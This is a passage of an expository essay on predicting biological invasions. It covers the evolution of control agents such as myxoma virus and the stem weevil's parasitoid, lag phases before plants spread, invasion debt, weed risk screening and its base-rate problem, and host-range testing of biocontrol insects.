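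The toad's southern boundary could move as well. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* compares toads from Queensland with toads from hotter, drier Western Australia, and concludes that the effect of temperature on how well they move has evolved rapidly. Kearney and colleagues had found no such change at the southern edge, though they noted that the climate there changes gradually with distance, which might give toads a chance to adapt. *Moving south* reports that water temperatures at the current southern limit are still well above those at which breeding fails, so cold water would not stop the toads yet.

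### Myxoma virus and rabbits

In biological control, the agent and the pest can evolve in response to each other. The best-documented case is the myxoma virus, which Australian authorities released against European rabbits in 1950 and rangers later used on Macquarie Island. In its natural host, a South American relative of the rabbit, the virus causes little more than a skin growth. The released strain killed an estimated 99.8 per cent of the European rabbits it infected. It cut the number of rabbits by more than 90 per cent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

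Within two years, slightly milder strains had taken over, although the authorities were still releasing virulent virus. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* puts the death rate from these strains at 90 to 99 per cent. A strain that kills 90 per cent would leave 100 of every 1,000 infected rabbits alive, compared with two for the original strain. Strains with death rates of 60 to 95 per cent later became dominant.

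The virus became milder because of how mosquitoes spread it. They pick it up from sores on an infected rabbit's skin, so a strain that kills within days has little time to spread. A very mild strain also spreads poorly, because the rabbit's immune system brings it under control. The strains that spread best were in between, and they still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

The rabbits were also evolving. The virologist Frank Fenner and others caught young wild rabbits after successive yearly outbreaks and infected them with the same weakened strain. Rabbits caught after later outbreaks were less likely to die.

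The virus then seems to have evolved in response. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s that cause the immune system of laboratory rabbits to collapse, some of which kill these rabbits faster than the 1950 strain did. The researchers interpret this as an adaptation to wild rabbits' resistance, which laboratory rabbits lack. The death rate therefore depends on both the virus strain and the rabbit population, and a test on laboratory rabbits could show the virus getting deadlier while wild rabbits died no more often than before.

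Events followed the same general course in Europe, where a separate strain released in France spread across the continent and milder viruses and resistant rabbits became common. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports evolutionary pathways distinct from those in Australia. After the Australian release, someone might reasonably have predicted the direction of change in Europe, but not the specific mutations. Researchers are still working out what the mutations do. *Insights into molecular mechanisms of poxvirus evolution and host range*, a 2026 review, describes one from Australia that disables a viral protein and greatly reduces the virus's growth in rabbit cells.

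### The Argentine stem weevil

The Argentine stem weevil costs New Zealand up to NZ$200 million a year in damaged pasture. Its larvae tunnel inside grass stems, where insecticides don't reach them. In the 1990s researchers released a South American wasp, *Microctonus hyperodae*, that lays a single egg inside an adult weevil. The weevil soon becomes sterile, and it dies when the wasp larva emerges.

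The wasp worked well at first, but farmers later began to see weevil damage again. *Apparent Acquired Resistance by a Weevil to Its Parasitoid* reports a notable decline in the share of weevils carrying a wasp in ryegrass pasture. It compares weevils collected in winter, when neither insect is developing and the share stays constant, which avoids most of the usual fluctuation. Tomasetto and colleagues (2017) put the decline at 44 per cent in records from across the country. The decline began about seven years after the wasp arrived at each place, even though the wasps were released in different years. Bad weather would have affected every place at once, so this timing points to evolution in the weevil.

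The wasp may have failed to keep up because of how it reproduces. It has no males, and females produce daughters without mating, so the wasps cannot combine useful genes from two parents as the sexually reproducing weevils can. *Asymmetry in reproduction strategies drives evolution of resistance in biological control systems* models this difference by giving the weevil some inherited variation and the wasp none. Resistance then evolves in the weevil, as expected from that assumption. The modellers had no data for the evolutionary values and took them from an older model, so the result supports the explanation but does not show how long resistance should take.

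Resistance also depends on the grass. *Plant-Mediated Behavioural Avoidance of a Weevil Towards Its Biological Control Agent* reports that weevils avoid the wasp more strongly on some species of ryegrass than on others. A single number for the wasp's effect on the weevil would therefore be wrong in some fields even if neither insect were evolving.

### The tamarisk beetle

Tamarisks are Eurasian shrubs that have taken over at least 360,000 hectares in the western United States and northern Mexico, mostly along rivers. In 2001 researchers introduced a leaf-eating beetle, *Diorhabda carinulata*, with some of the beetles coming from a site in China at about 44 degrees north. Adults stop breeding and prepare for winter when the days become short enough, which seemed likely to keep the beetles out of the south.

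Suppose a beetle stops breeding once days are shorter than 14.5 hours. At 44 degrees north, days become that short in early August. At 33 degrees, the latitude of southern Arizona, even the longest day lasts only about 14.3 hours, so the beetle would never breed. A climate match based on temperature and rainfall would not reveal this barrier, but planners who knew about it could easily have treated it as permanent.

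*Evolution of reproductive life-history and dispersal traits during the range expansion* explains that as tamarisk beetles spread south, they evolved to respond to shorter days, which kept their dormancy in step with the local seasons. Their spread took them into the habitat of the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird that often nests in tamarisk where the shrub has replaced native trees. When the beetles strip the leaves in summer, they can expose the bird's nests.

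The beetle became a threat to the flycatcher even though it remained a specialist on tamarisk, as tests of its host range had predicted. The mistake was in predicting where it would live. *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles (Diorhabda spp.)* describes another source of change, interbreeding among related beetles introduced to control tamarisk. Tests on each kind separately would not show what their hybrids can do.

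### How often do agents change?

Biological control failures like the stem weevil case seem to be uncommon. *Genetic Diversity in Invasive Populations of Argentine Stem Weevil*, a study of that case, describes control agents as generally remaining effective once established. One reason is that most agents can evolve in response to changes in the pest. Another is that New Zealand's pastures, where this failure occurred, are unusually uniform, with few plant species and few other enemies of the weevil.

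Host ranges can also be stable. The knapweed gall flies still kept to knapweeds after 30 years. That is plausible for a specialist insect, which may need several inherited changes to find, accept and survive on a new plant. The tamarisk beetle, by contrast, only had to adjust the day length at which it stopped breeding. But one well-studied release can't show how often host ranges change, and an agent with a stable diet can still spread or become less effective.

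A second wasp in New Zealand, *Microctonus aethiopoides*, may show whether the stem weevil's resistance could have been foreseen. A Moroccan strain, which reproduces sexually, was introduced in 1982 to control the lucerne weevil. It was ineffective against the clover root weevil, so researchers released an Irish strain in 2006 that reproduces without mating. If asexual reproduction was the main problem for the stem weevil's wasp, the Irish strain should be at risk too. *Using Genomic Data to Infer Evolutionary Processes in the Asexual Parasitoid*, published in December 2025, uses the wasp's DNA to study how it is evolving. Such work can show how much genetic variation a wasp has left to evolve with, but forecasting resistance would also require the same information about the weevil it attacks.

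Simulations can now include inheritance and movement for very large numbers of individuals. *Population Genetics Meets Ecology* (2025) demonstrates this with the cane toad's spread across Australia. Established toad populations reach about 8,000 per square kilometre, but the researchers set the limit at 1,000 to keep the computation manageable, and adjusted it over several trial runs until the spread looked reasonably realistic. They could do this because they already knew how the toads had spread, whereas people planning a new release would have no record of its spread to compare with.

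## Species that stay harmless for decades and then spread

The laurel fig, an Asian tree that Florida's towns planted for shade, grew there for about 60 years without spreading by itself. In the 1970s its seedlings began to come up on walls, in woodland and in the crowns of other trees. The period between a species' arrival and its rapid increase is called the *lag phase*. During this phase, a species' past behaviour can't be used to predict whether it will become a pest, because future pests have so far done as little harm as species that will stay harmless.

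### Growth that only looks like a lag

Some apparent lags are just exponential growth at a constant rate. Suppose ten plants arrive and their number doubles every year. After t years there are 10 × 2^t plants, so the population passes 10,000 in the tenth year. If botanists first notice the plant at about that point, it will seem to have been absent for ten years and then to spread suddenly, reaching about ten million after another ten. If the population grew by 10 per cent a year instead, it would take about 72 years to reach 10,000. The growth rate per plant stays constant in both cases, so anyone who had counted the first few generations accurately could have predicted the rest.

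Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, define a lag as a period of slow increase followed by a faster one, so they do not count this as a lag. In the standard model of spread, a front speeds up only if the growth rate r or the diffusion coefficient D rises, so a lag by their definition means that at least one of them rose.

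### Evidence from dried plants

Almost nobody surveys a new plant before it becomes a problem, so researchers use herbaria, collections of dried plants labelled with the place and date of collection. The number of specimens depends on both how common the plant was and how many botanists were collecting. If a species made up one of the 100 alien plant specimens collected in 1900 and ten of the 1,000 collected in 1950, its share did not change.

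In *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010) made this correction and added up each species' records year by year. They then tested whether a slow phase followed by a fast one fitted the running total better than a single phase. They found lags in at least 95 per cent of their New Zealand cases. Larkin (2012) used the same method in the upper Midwest of the United States and found lags in 77 per cent of cases.

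Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed both sets of data and found lags in only 28 and 40 per cent of cases, with average lengths of 25 and 33 years. They objected that a running total of specimens carries each year's error into the next, which makes the data look more certain than they are. The earlier models also assumed that the collecting rate jumps as soon as a lag ends, when the plant would still be rare. Hyndman and colleagues instead used the number of specimens from each year and looked for a flat period followed by a rise. When they treated years without specimens as missing data, the shares with lags fell to 12 and 25 per cent.

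Even the lower figures are uncertain in both directions. Many of the series are too short or patchy to reveal a brief lag, and the method can produce a false lag when a population has grown slowly but steadily. Sea rocket, a beach plant, appeared to have a 52-year lag in Australia that ended in 1949. But collectors found it in Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria during those years, so it was probably already spreading fast along the south coast.

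The largest survey, *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024), uses the same method. It covers 3,505 plant species in nine regions, including Australia, Japan, Madagascar and the United States. Counting each species once for every region it had invaded gave 5,711 cases, of which 35 per cent had a lag. The share ranged from 24 per cent in New Zealand's North Island to 40 per cent in the United States. The average lag was about 40 years, and 13 per cent of lags in the United Kingdom exceeded a century.

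The longest lag was 320 years, for the sycamore in Britain, first recorded there in 1613. Early botanists were few and left long gaps in the record, which may explain that figure as much as the tree's own behavior does.

Lags are hard to predict from a plant's behaviour elsewhere. Of 1,292 species that had invaded more than one region, 12 per cent always had a lag, 30 per cent never did, and 58 per cent had one in some regions but not others. Chance alone would produce a similar mix. If every invasion had an independent 35 per cent chance of a lag, 12 per cent of the species in two regions would have a lag in both, and 46 per cent would have one in a single region. Traits helped predict lags only a little. Self-fertilising annuals were less likely to have a lag, and most plants with lags of over a century were perennials.

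### A missing partner arrives

Fig trees depend on tiny wasps for pollination, and each species of fig generally has its own species of wasp. A female wasp crawls into a fig, pollinates the flowers inside and lays her eggs in some of them. Her daughters carry pollen to another fig. Without the right wasp, the tree produces no viable seeds.

Gardeners had planted more than 60 foreign fig species in southern Florida by the time Nadel, Frank and Knight's *Escapees and Accomplices* reported that three had become weeds, the three whose pollinating wasps had arrived. The laurel fig was in Florida before 1912, according to the Florida Natural Areas Inventory's *Ficus microcarpa*, but its wasp and its wild seedlings were first found there in the early 1970s. Sixty years of observation had correctly shown that the tree could not reproduce from seed in Florida, but the cause was the missing wasp rather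 than anything about the tree.

Someone could have foreseen this from what happened in Hawaii, where people released the same wasp in 1920 and 1921 to help with reforestation and the fig then began to spread (Bradley and Gann, 1996, *Element Stewardship Abstract for Ficus microcarpa*). A plant can also start to spread long after its pollinator has disappeared. Studies in Singapore in the 1930s suggested that the India rubber tree, another fig, had lost its wasp and was extinct in the wild. Harrison, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *Pollination of Ficus elastica*, report that wild seedlings began appearing in Singapore around 2005, and they identify the wasp that was pollinating the trees.

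### The surroundings change

In the autumn of 2009 the spiny water flea, a predatory crustacean from Eurasia, appeared in enormous numbers in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin. Biologists who regularly sampled the lake's plankton assumed that it had just arrived. Sediment cores and museum specimens later showed that it had probably lived there for at least a decade, too scarce for the sampling to detect (Vander Zanden, Gorsky and colleagues, 2024, *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species*). One unusually cool summer had let it multiply, and it left so many eggs in the lake bed that it stayed abundant in later years.

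The water flea ate the lake's *Daphnia*, small grazers that keep the water clear by eating algae. *Daphnia* biomass fell by more than 90 per cent, and visibility in the water fell by a metre. Reducing phosphorus pollution enough to restore the old clarity would cost an estimated $86.5 million to $163 million. In most other lakes the water flea has remained fairly scarce and has had no noticeable effect on clarity, so a forecast based on those lakes would have wrongly predicted little change in this one.

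A gradual change can also end a lag. Cordgrass grew sparsely in the northern Wadden Sea, off Germany, from the 1920s because the water was usually too cold for its seeds to germinate well. Springs now come earlier, and the grass is spreading. Changes in land use can do the same. Lenda and colleagues (2012) attributed an invasion of walnut trees in Europe to abandoned farmland combined with an increase in an animal that carries the seeds.

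A plant may also reach a better place without any change in the environment. Robeck and colleagues compared the climates where 553 species grew during and after their lags. The average climate had shifted significantly for 81 per cent, usually towards colder places. Any spreading plant will meet new climates, so for comparison the researchers split the records of 1,849 species without a lag into earlier and later parts. The shifts between those parts were smaller, which suggests that climate played some role in ending the lags. But shifts tended to be smaller for species with more specimens from the lag, so some plants may already have been growing in the "new" climates before anyone collected them there. The comparison also can't show whether a better climate started the spread or the plant reached it by spreading.

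### New genes, or a lost competitor

A few founders carry only a small part of their species' genetic variation, which limits how far their descendants can adapt. Later introductions can add more variation. Brown anoles, small lizards from Cuba and nearby islands, reached the Florida Keys in the late nineteenth century but did not spread widely in Florida until the middle of the twentieth. Kolbe and colleagues (2004) traced the Florida lizards to at least eight introductions from different parts of the native range, and found more genetic variation in them than in native populations. The delay is consistent with added variation helping the lizards spread, but later introductions also put lizards in more places, which alone could have started the spread.

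Field experiments support a different cause for the gem clam's delayed spread. This small clam from the American east coast reached Bodega Harbor in California by about 1960 and stayed scarce for more than 30 years among two similar native clams. Then the European green crab arrived. It preferred to eat the larger native clams and cut their density from about 10,000 per square yard to fewer than 1,000. According to UC Davis, Edwin Grosholz's experiments showed that competition from the native clams had held the gem clam back, and it spread rapidly once they declined. In a Lotka-Volterra model, the drop in native clams could explain the outbreak without any change in the effect of each one. A model with accurate interaction strengths could have predicted the outbreak if it had included the crab.

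On Christmas Island, native red land crabs kept the giant African snail out of the rainforest. Yellow crazy ants, an introduced species, killed the crabs where they formed dense colonies. *Secondary invasion* reports, based on seven years of records, that the snail was 253 times more likely to invade forest with these colonies than forest without them.

### Invasion debt

If many species are still in a lag, a region will have more invasions in future even if no new species arrive. Ecologists call this expected increase *invasion debt*. *Invasion debt* (Rouget, Robertson and colleagues, 2016) divides it into four parts: species that people are likely to introduce, introduced species that will establish, established species that will occupy more land, and harm that will grow. The first part covers species that have not yet arrived, so an estimate of the total debt will exceed the debt from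 species already present. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines the debt over a set period and assumes that nobody intervenes.

The best-known evidence is *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt* (Essl, Dullinger and colleagues, 2011), which compared the number of established alien species in 28 European countries with indicators of economic activity. Across ten groups, from mosses to mammals, the number of species matched the indicators from 1900 better than those from 2000. The link with the past was weaker for birds and insects, which disperse easily. Essl and colleagues infer that the full effects of today's trade will not appear for several decades. This assumes that the delays will be similar for modern trade, and that better border controls will not break the link between trade and alien species. The correlation also does not show how many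 future pests to expect.

*Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions* similarly found that past trade and governance explained recent numbers of alien species better than current trade and governance did. But its data on both went back only to 1996, so it could not test for delays of half a century.

Surveys can measure part of the debt by finding populations that nobody knew about. Wisconsin's official list showed at least one of six invasive species in about 8 per cent of the state's lakes. Researchers surveyed 458 lakes of different types, weighted the results to represent the whole state, and estimated the true figure at 39 per cent. That implies the list was missing roughly 4,400 invaded lakes. Vander Zanden and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often such populations break out, so the estimate does not predict how many outbreaks will follow.

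### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose that each year a species has a constant 3 per cent chance of encountering a change that lets it start to spread. It has about a 22 per cent chance of not spreading for 50 years, and if it doesn't, it still has a 78 per cent chance of starting to spread in the next 50. Fifty harmless years are therefore weak evidence that a single species will stay harmless. Records for many species are more useful. If 200 species had been present for 50 years and five had started to spread, the average risk would be about one in 2,000 per species per year. But that average applies only while conditions stay much the same, and it would not have shown that the laurel fig needed a wasp to spread.

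A long harmless period may still be mildly reassuring. A 2025 study of New Zealand garden plants, *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times*, used more than 130 years of nursery catalogues to date their introductions. The plants that invaded natural areas had generally taken less time to start growing wild than other plants that escaped from gardens. However, plants that took longer to start growing wild have also had less time to invade, which could account for some of the difference.

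Osunkoya (2021), writing about weeds in Queensland, argues that risk assessments should include "sleeper" weeds because weeds are easiest to control while their populations are small. Robeck and colleagues likewise advise against using a species' present status to predict its future, and recommend stricter quarantine to keep sleepers out of districts with a suitable climate. Sleepers are difficult to find, however. Biologists can test lake water for traces of a species' DNA, but trials on two scarce invaders in Wisconsin gave mixed results.

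Monitoring programmes can also watch for whatever might end the lag. Nadel and colleagues thought that conditions in Florida might suit the wasps that pollinate two more planted figs, so inspectors could look for those wasps as well as for seedlings. Records of where a species has become invasive can help them decide which species to watch first. Early detection matters because a partner species may be impossible to remove once it has established itself. In Bermuda, people tried to eliminate the laurel fig's wasp by pruning all the trees that bore figs, but they failed, probably because they could not find every tree.

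## Why a record of past invasions predicts better than traits

Border inspectors have to judge a plant or animal before it has lived in their country. They can compare its *traits*, such as seed size, growth rate or diet, with those of known invaders. Or they can look at its *invasion history*, meaning what it did in other places where people introduced it. A forecast from history needs only the assumption that a species will do again what it has done before, while a forecast from traits needs at least a statistical pattern linking a trait to invasion.

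### Few traits work across groups

*Progress in invasion biology* (Kolar and Lodge, 2001) reviewed the first quantitative attempts to predict invaders, which covered only a few groups of organisms. Plants were more likely to be invasive if they had invaded somewhere before and if they could reproduce without seeds. Birds were more likely to establish when people released more of them and did so more often, factors that depend on the people rather than the bird.

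Current Results' *What Makes a Successful Invader?* summarises a larger review by Keith Hayes and Simon Barry (2008). They collected 49 studies testing 115 characteristics in seven groups, including plants, insects, mammals and shellfish. Three characteristics predicted establishment in at least four independent datasets, with no contrary results: a matching climate, a history of invasion and the number of individuals that arrived. Diet, body size, number of offspring and time to maturity were not consistently related to success in birds, mammals and fish.

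Hayes and Barry found far fewer predictors of what a species does after it establishes than of whether it establishes. Across groups, only a matching climate was consistently associated with how widely a species spread, and no single group had two independent data sets to support this. Their evidence that invasion history is a useful predictor is therefore mostly about whether a species establishes, and many established species do little harm.

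Traits can still be useful predictors within a narrow group. According to a University of Notre Dame statement, *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), the biologist David Lodge thinks the reproductive rate of snails and clams is a good guide to the damage they might do. But the traits that matter can change from one habitat to the next. Lloret and colleagues (2005) studied introduced plants on five Mediterranean islands and found that fleshy, water-storing leaves or stems helped on disturbed ground, a long flowering season helped on farmland, and seed dispersal by animals helped in semi-natural vegetation. They found no well-defined set of traits that distinguished invaders in general.

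### Predicting harm from earlier invasions

In *Is invasion history a useful tool for predicting the impacts*, Kulhanek, Ricciardi and Leung (2011) tested whether a species' earlier invasions can also predict how it will affect its surroundings. They took 19 aquatic species from a list of the world's 100 worst invaders and found 218 articles on their ecological effects. They sorted the effects into 66 categories, such as the effect of rainbow trout on amphibians, and checked whether the studies in each category agreed on the direction of change.

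Only 23 categories had enough records to test. In 21 of them, the studies agreed more than chance would explain. For example, all 12 records of mosquitofish's effect on native fish showed harm, and all 19 records of carp's effect on turbidity showed cloudier water. The exceptions were the effect of carp on zooplankton, with five increases and five declines, and the effect of a Mediterranean mussel on snails and their relatives.

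The record of past invasions correctly predicted 21 directions of change out of 23 without an interaction matrix, compared with nine out of 12 for the food-web model of Gatun Lake. But Kulhanek and colleagues counted only studies that reported a change, so a lake where trout had no effect on amphibians would not have appeared in their data. They also chose species notorious for doing harm, which probably made the results more consistent.

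They then tried to predict the size of the effects of common carp, the best-studied species. Using data from 30 studies, they built models that related carp biomass per hectare to water plants, turbidity and six other measures. The models' predictions explained 91 per cent of the variation in 23 measurements that they had kept back for testing.

That figure is weaker evidence about the effects of carp than it seems. Each prediction started from a measurement at the same site without carp, and the test pooled seven quantities whose typical values differ widely, so a forecast that carp would change nothing might also have scored well. To make a prediction for a new site, a manager would also need to know the carp biomass there, which nobody can measure before the carp arrive.

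### What a record includes

An earlier invasion tests the whole organism in a real community. The outcome reflects the enemies the species left behind, the defences native species lacked, and any indirect effects that had time to develop, whether or not anyone has identified them. A trait-based forecast includes only the traits someone thought to list. The growers' case for the cane toad covered what toads eat and when they feed, but left out their poison. A record from a country whose predators had never encountered toads would have included predator deaths, even if nobody there knew the cause.

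Sometimes the new setting is nearly the same as the old one in the way that matters. The National Academies' *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) gives the example of cereal fungi, where a fungus that infects a certain variety of wheat in Australia is just as likely to infect it in the United States or western Europe. Records from different settings are also useful, because a species that has spread on three continents probably doesn't owe its success to a peculiarity of one place.

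### Where a record misleads

A species that nobody has moved before has no record. An empty record can also be hard to interpret, since the species may have failed elsewhere, may never have had the chance to invade, or may still be in a lag phase.

Harm also depends on the place. The laurel fig had been in Florida for decades before its wasp arrived, and the spiny water flea did far more damage in Lake Mendota than in most other lakes. *What have we learned from aquatic invasions* calls invasion history the best predictor of a species' invasiveness and impact, but notes that the size of an impact often varies greatly between sites even when its type and direction do not. A species can also spread into climates it did not occupy before, though few seem to do so extensively.

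A long record can also mislead, because a species may have one as a result of being released often. Suppose two bird species each have a 10 per cent chance of establishing whenever people release them in a new country. If people release the first species in 20 countries and the second in two, the first has an 88 per cent chance of establishing in at least one country, and the second has a 19 per cent chance. An inspector comparing their records would probably judge the first a proven invader and the second harmless, although they are equally good at invading.

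Human effort can substantially affect whether an introduced species establishes. *Global analysis of factors affecting the outcome of freshwater fish introductions* reports that fish established in 76 per cent of cases when people wanted them to, and in 57 per cent when people farmed or used them without that aim, probably because people released more fish when they wanted a wild population. For birds, Vall-llosera and Sol (2009) also cite earlier evidence that the number released is the main factor in establishment.

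The fish study also used a classification tree, a machine-learning method that sorts cases using a series of simple questions. The tree correctly classified only 60 per cent of the 789 cases used to build it. About 64 per cent of all the introductions succeeded, so predicting success every time would probably have worked about as well.

Dividing a species' successes by the number of attempts would remove some of the bias, but failed releases often leave no record. The bias can sometimes help prediction, though. If gardeners in 20 countries have wanted a plant, gardeners in the next country will probably want it too and give it many chances to escape.

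### The Australian Weed Risk Assessment

Australia's quarantine service has used a questionnaire called the Weed Risk Assessment since the late 1990s to decide which new plants people may import. Pheloung's *Predicting the weed potential of plant introductions* described the system and its aims, which included keeping costs low and detecting plants that harm natural habitats as well as farms. According to *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, the questionnaire has 49 questions about where a plant grows, its undesirable features, its biology and its ecology. Inspectors accept plants that score below one, reject those that score above six, and evaluate the rest further.

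The questionnaire weights a plant's history as a weed more heavily than most of its traits. Most questions about traits, such as whether the plant has spines, add one point for a yes. If the Australian climate suits the plant, a record as a farm weed elsewhere adds four points, and so does a record as a weed of natural habitats. Both records together add eight points, which is enough for rejection unless other answers lower the total.

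Researchers have tested the Australian Weed Risk Assessment in places it was not designed for, including Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic. Gordon (2008), in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, reports that on average it correctly rejected 90 per cent of major invaders and correctly accepted 70 per cent of harmless plants. Many of the other harmless plants may have needed further evaluation rather than being rejected. A second set of questions reduced the share of plants needing further evaluation from 27 to 10 per cent.

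Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, gives several reasons to think that tests of such systems overstate their accuracy:

- The people scoring a plant often already know whether it is a weed.
- Researchers may drop plants for which they have too little information. These are likely to include many plants with no history elsewhere, which are the hardest to judge.
- They often measure traits on plants in the new range, where the plants may grow more vigorously than they do at home. A real inspector would have only the measurements from home.

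Hindsight can affect the history questions too. If a plant reached Florida in 1900 and became a weed in Hawaii in 1980, a modern test would count the Hawaiian record, but an inspector in 1900 could not have known about it. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* found that overall accuracy in Florida did not depend much on differences in testing methods. But the Florida test used plants that had already had time to invade, so it does not show how well inspectors would do with new arrivals.

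### Why most rejected plants may be harmless

If pests are rare, most of the plants that an accurate test rejects can still be harmless. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune raised this *base-rate problem* for weed screening in 1999. The base rate is the share of all imported species that would become pests.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 imported species would become pests, a base rate of 2 per cent. Suppose also that the test is right 85 per cent of the time for both pests and harmless species. It rejects 17 of the 20 pests, but it also rejects 15 per cent of the 980 harmless species, or 147. Only 17 of the 164 rejected species, about 10 per cent, would have become pests.

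Lonsdale uses the base rate to explain a disagreement among ecologists. Some had called it futile to predict the outcome of an introduction, while others reported very accurate screening systems. Both could be right, because if few species are weeds, a system can classify most species correctly and still be wrong about most of those it rejects. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung allowed for the unusually high share of weeds among the plants used to develop the Australian system, and confirmed that a plant's chance of being a weed, given its score, depends heavily on the base rate.

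Nobody knows the base rate well. *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith, 1999) cites an estimate that 0.23 per cent of the plant species imported to Australia have become weeds. But 13 per cent of the 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia as possible pasture plants became weeds.

### When screening still pays

A screening system can be worthwhile even if most of the plants it rejects would have been harmless, because a weed may cost far more than a harmless plant is worth. *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017) estimates, in the higher of two sets of figures, that trade in a new plant is worth $410,000 on average and that a weed causes losses of $9.32 million. The first figure is 4.4 per cent of the second, so on these figures rejecting a plant saves money on average if it has more than about a 4 per cent chance of becoming a weed.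 The rejected plants in the example had a 10 per cent chance.

The table applies these values to 1,000 plants at three base rates, with a test that is right 85 per cent of the time. The net gain is the weed damage avoided minus the trade lost.

| Base rate | Pests rejected | Harmless plants rejected | Pests as a share of rejections | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 2 | 150 | 1.3% | −$44 million |
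| 2% | 17 | 147 | 10% | $91 million |
| 13% | 111 | 131 | 46% | $931 million |

Screening breaks even at a base rate of about 0.8 per cent. Below that, inspectors could still avoid a loss by rejecting only plants with very high scores, though they would then admit more pests.

Most published economic studies favour screening. The statistical model in *Cost-sensitive risk assessment* was much less accurate than the test in the example. It caught 59 per cent of weeds and wrongly flagged 23 per cent of other plants, but its estimated net benefit was still $100,000 to $140,000 per species assessed. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* puts the net benefit for imported reptiles and amphibians at about $54,000 to $141,000 per species. Lodge, Reuben Keller and David Finnoff found that Australia's plant screening also produced a net benefit, even using low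 estimates of weed damage and high estimates of the value of garden plants.

*Weed risk assessment*, a review of the method, concludes instead that such systems are usually not accurate enough at low base rates, even after allowing for costs and benefits. Based on the figures in the table, that conclusion would be right if the base rate is near 0.23 per cent but wrong if it is near 2 per cent.

The value of the lost plants also matters. Of the 463 pasture species, 96 per cent turned out to be useless, so rejecting most of the harmless ones would have meant losing very little of value. Smith recommended using import records to calculate the base rate for new plants, but Australia has no reliable record of how many plant species people introduced after the first 20 years of European settlement.

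## How tests of biological control agents failed and were reformed

People who release a biological control agent want it to breed quickly, spread on its own and persist. Louda, Pemberton and colleagues (2003), in *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?*, point out that these abilities make an agent more dangerous if it can also live on native species. An inspector can reject a garden plant because it has invaded another country, but people choose a control agent hoping it will invade, so its safety depends largely on what it eats.

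Before the 1950s, entomologists often preferred agents that ate many species. *The Strength of Biological Control in the Battle against Invasive Pests* (Hoddle, 2004) explains that they expected these generalists to control several pests at once and to survive on native insects when the pests became scarce. But such agents can keep killing native insects long after they have reduced the pest.

Sugar planters took small Indian mongooses to Hawaii in 1883 to kill the rats in their cane fields. Mongooses hunt by day and rats are active mainly at night, and there is little evidence that the cane benefited. The mongooses did eat ground-nesting birds and their eggs. In the 1950s the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail, was brought to Hawaii to control pest snails. It drove some native snails to extinction, according to Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025).

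Practitioners reply that the early releases of mongooses and cane toads were not biological control as they now practise it. Sheppard and colleagues credit the risk assessments that began in the 1950s with making unpredicted harm rare. That is a fair answer about the mongoose, but entomologists tested a weevil for several years in the 1960s and it still went on to damage native thistles across North America.

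### How a host-range test works

Researchers developed most of the methods for insects that eat weeds, because an agent that attacks the wrong plant could ruin a crop. A full set of tests has five parts:

1. *Choosing the plants.* Researchers start with the weed's closest relatives, an approach that A. J. Wapshere set out in 1974 and that is known as the centrifugal phylogenetic method. Related plants tend to share the traits by which a specialised insect recognises its food. Researchers also add crops, threatened species and plants eaten by the agent's own relatives.
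2. *No-choice trials.* They shut the insect in with a single plant species, so that it must accept the plant or go without. This gives an estimate of the fundamental host range.
3. *Choice trials.* They offer several plants at once, usually including the weed, to find out which the insect prefers.
4. *Development trials.* They put eggs or larvae on each plant and see whether healthy adults emerge. If adults nibble a plant but their larvae die on it, the plant cannot support a population by itself.
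5. *Field surveys.* They look for the insect on other plants in its native range, which is the best guide to its realised host range.

Laboratory results can conflict with field records. In no-choice laboratory trials, three leaf beetles proposed for use against nightshade weeds in South Africa developed on eggplant and on several native nightshades. But nobody had recorded them as pests of eggplant in their native range, and South Africa released them. One of them now heavily damages its target, and *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) reports only one known attack on eggplant, in a private vegetable patch. Regulators who relied on the no-choice trials alone would have rejected a useful agent.

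Choice trials can make the opposite error and clear a plant that the agent will attack. Researchers judged that a beetle that eats broom seeds would not attack tree lucerne, a related shrub, but they had run only choice trials, and the beetle attacked the shrub after release. A seed-eating insect that becomes active when its usual host has no pods may find only another plant's pods, and then its preference for the usual host no longer protects the other plant. Hinz and colleagues therefore recommend giving priority to no-choice trials.

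A test also can't show whether an insect will attack a plant that researchers left out. In 1995 Australia released a sap-sucking bug against lantana, a weedy shrub, and the bug attacked fiddlewood, a popular garden tree. Later surveys in Mexico, where the bug comes from, found it living on fiddlewood at low density. If researchers had done those surveys before the tests, they would probably have included the tree.

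### The thistle weevil

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a Eurasian weevil whose larvae develop in thistle flowerheads and reduce the number of seeds the plants produce. Entomologists released it in North America from 1968 to control musk thistle and other European thistles that had become weeds. Helmut Zwölfer, who worked in Europe, produced most of the test results.

The tests, summarised by Louda and colleagues, measured which plants the weevil would accept and which it preferred. In the field in Europe, the weevil used seven of nine species of *Carduus*, the genus of musk thistle, and four of 17 species of *Cirsium*, the genus to which North America's native thistles belong. In no-choice trials, adults ate 12 of 16 European thistles. In choice trials, they preferred musk thistle leaves to nine of the 11 alternatives. Larvae developed fully on all four European species tested, although adults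 raised on *Cirsium* were 10 per cent smaller than their parents from musk thistle. North America has more than 90 species of *Cirsium*. The trials included leaves from one of them, which the weevils accepted inconsistently, and did not test whether larvae could develop on any North American species.

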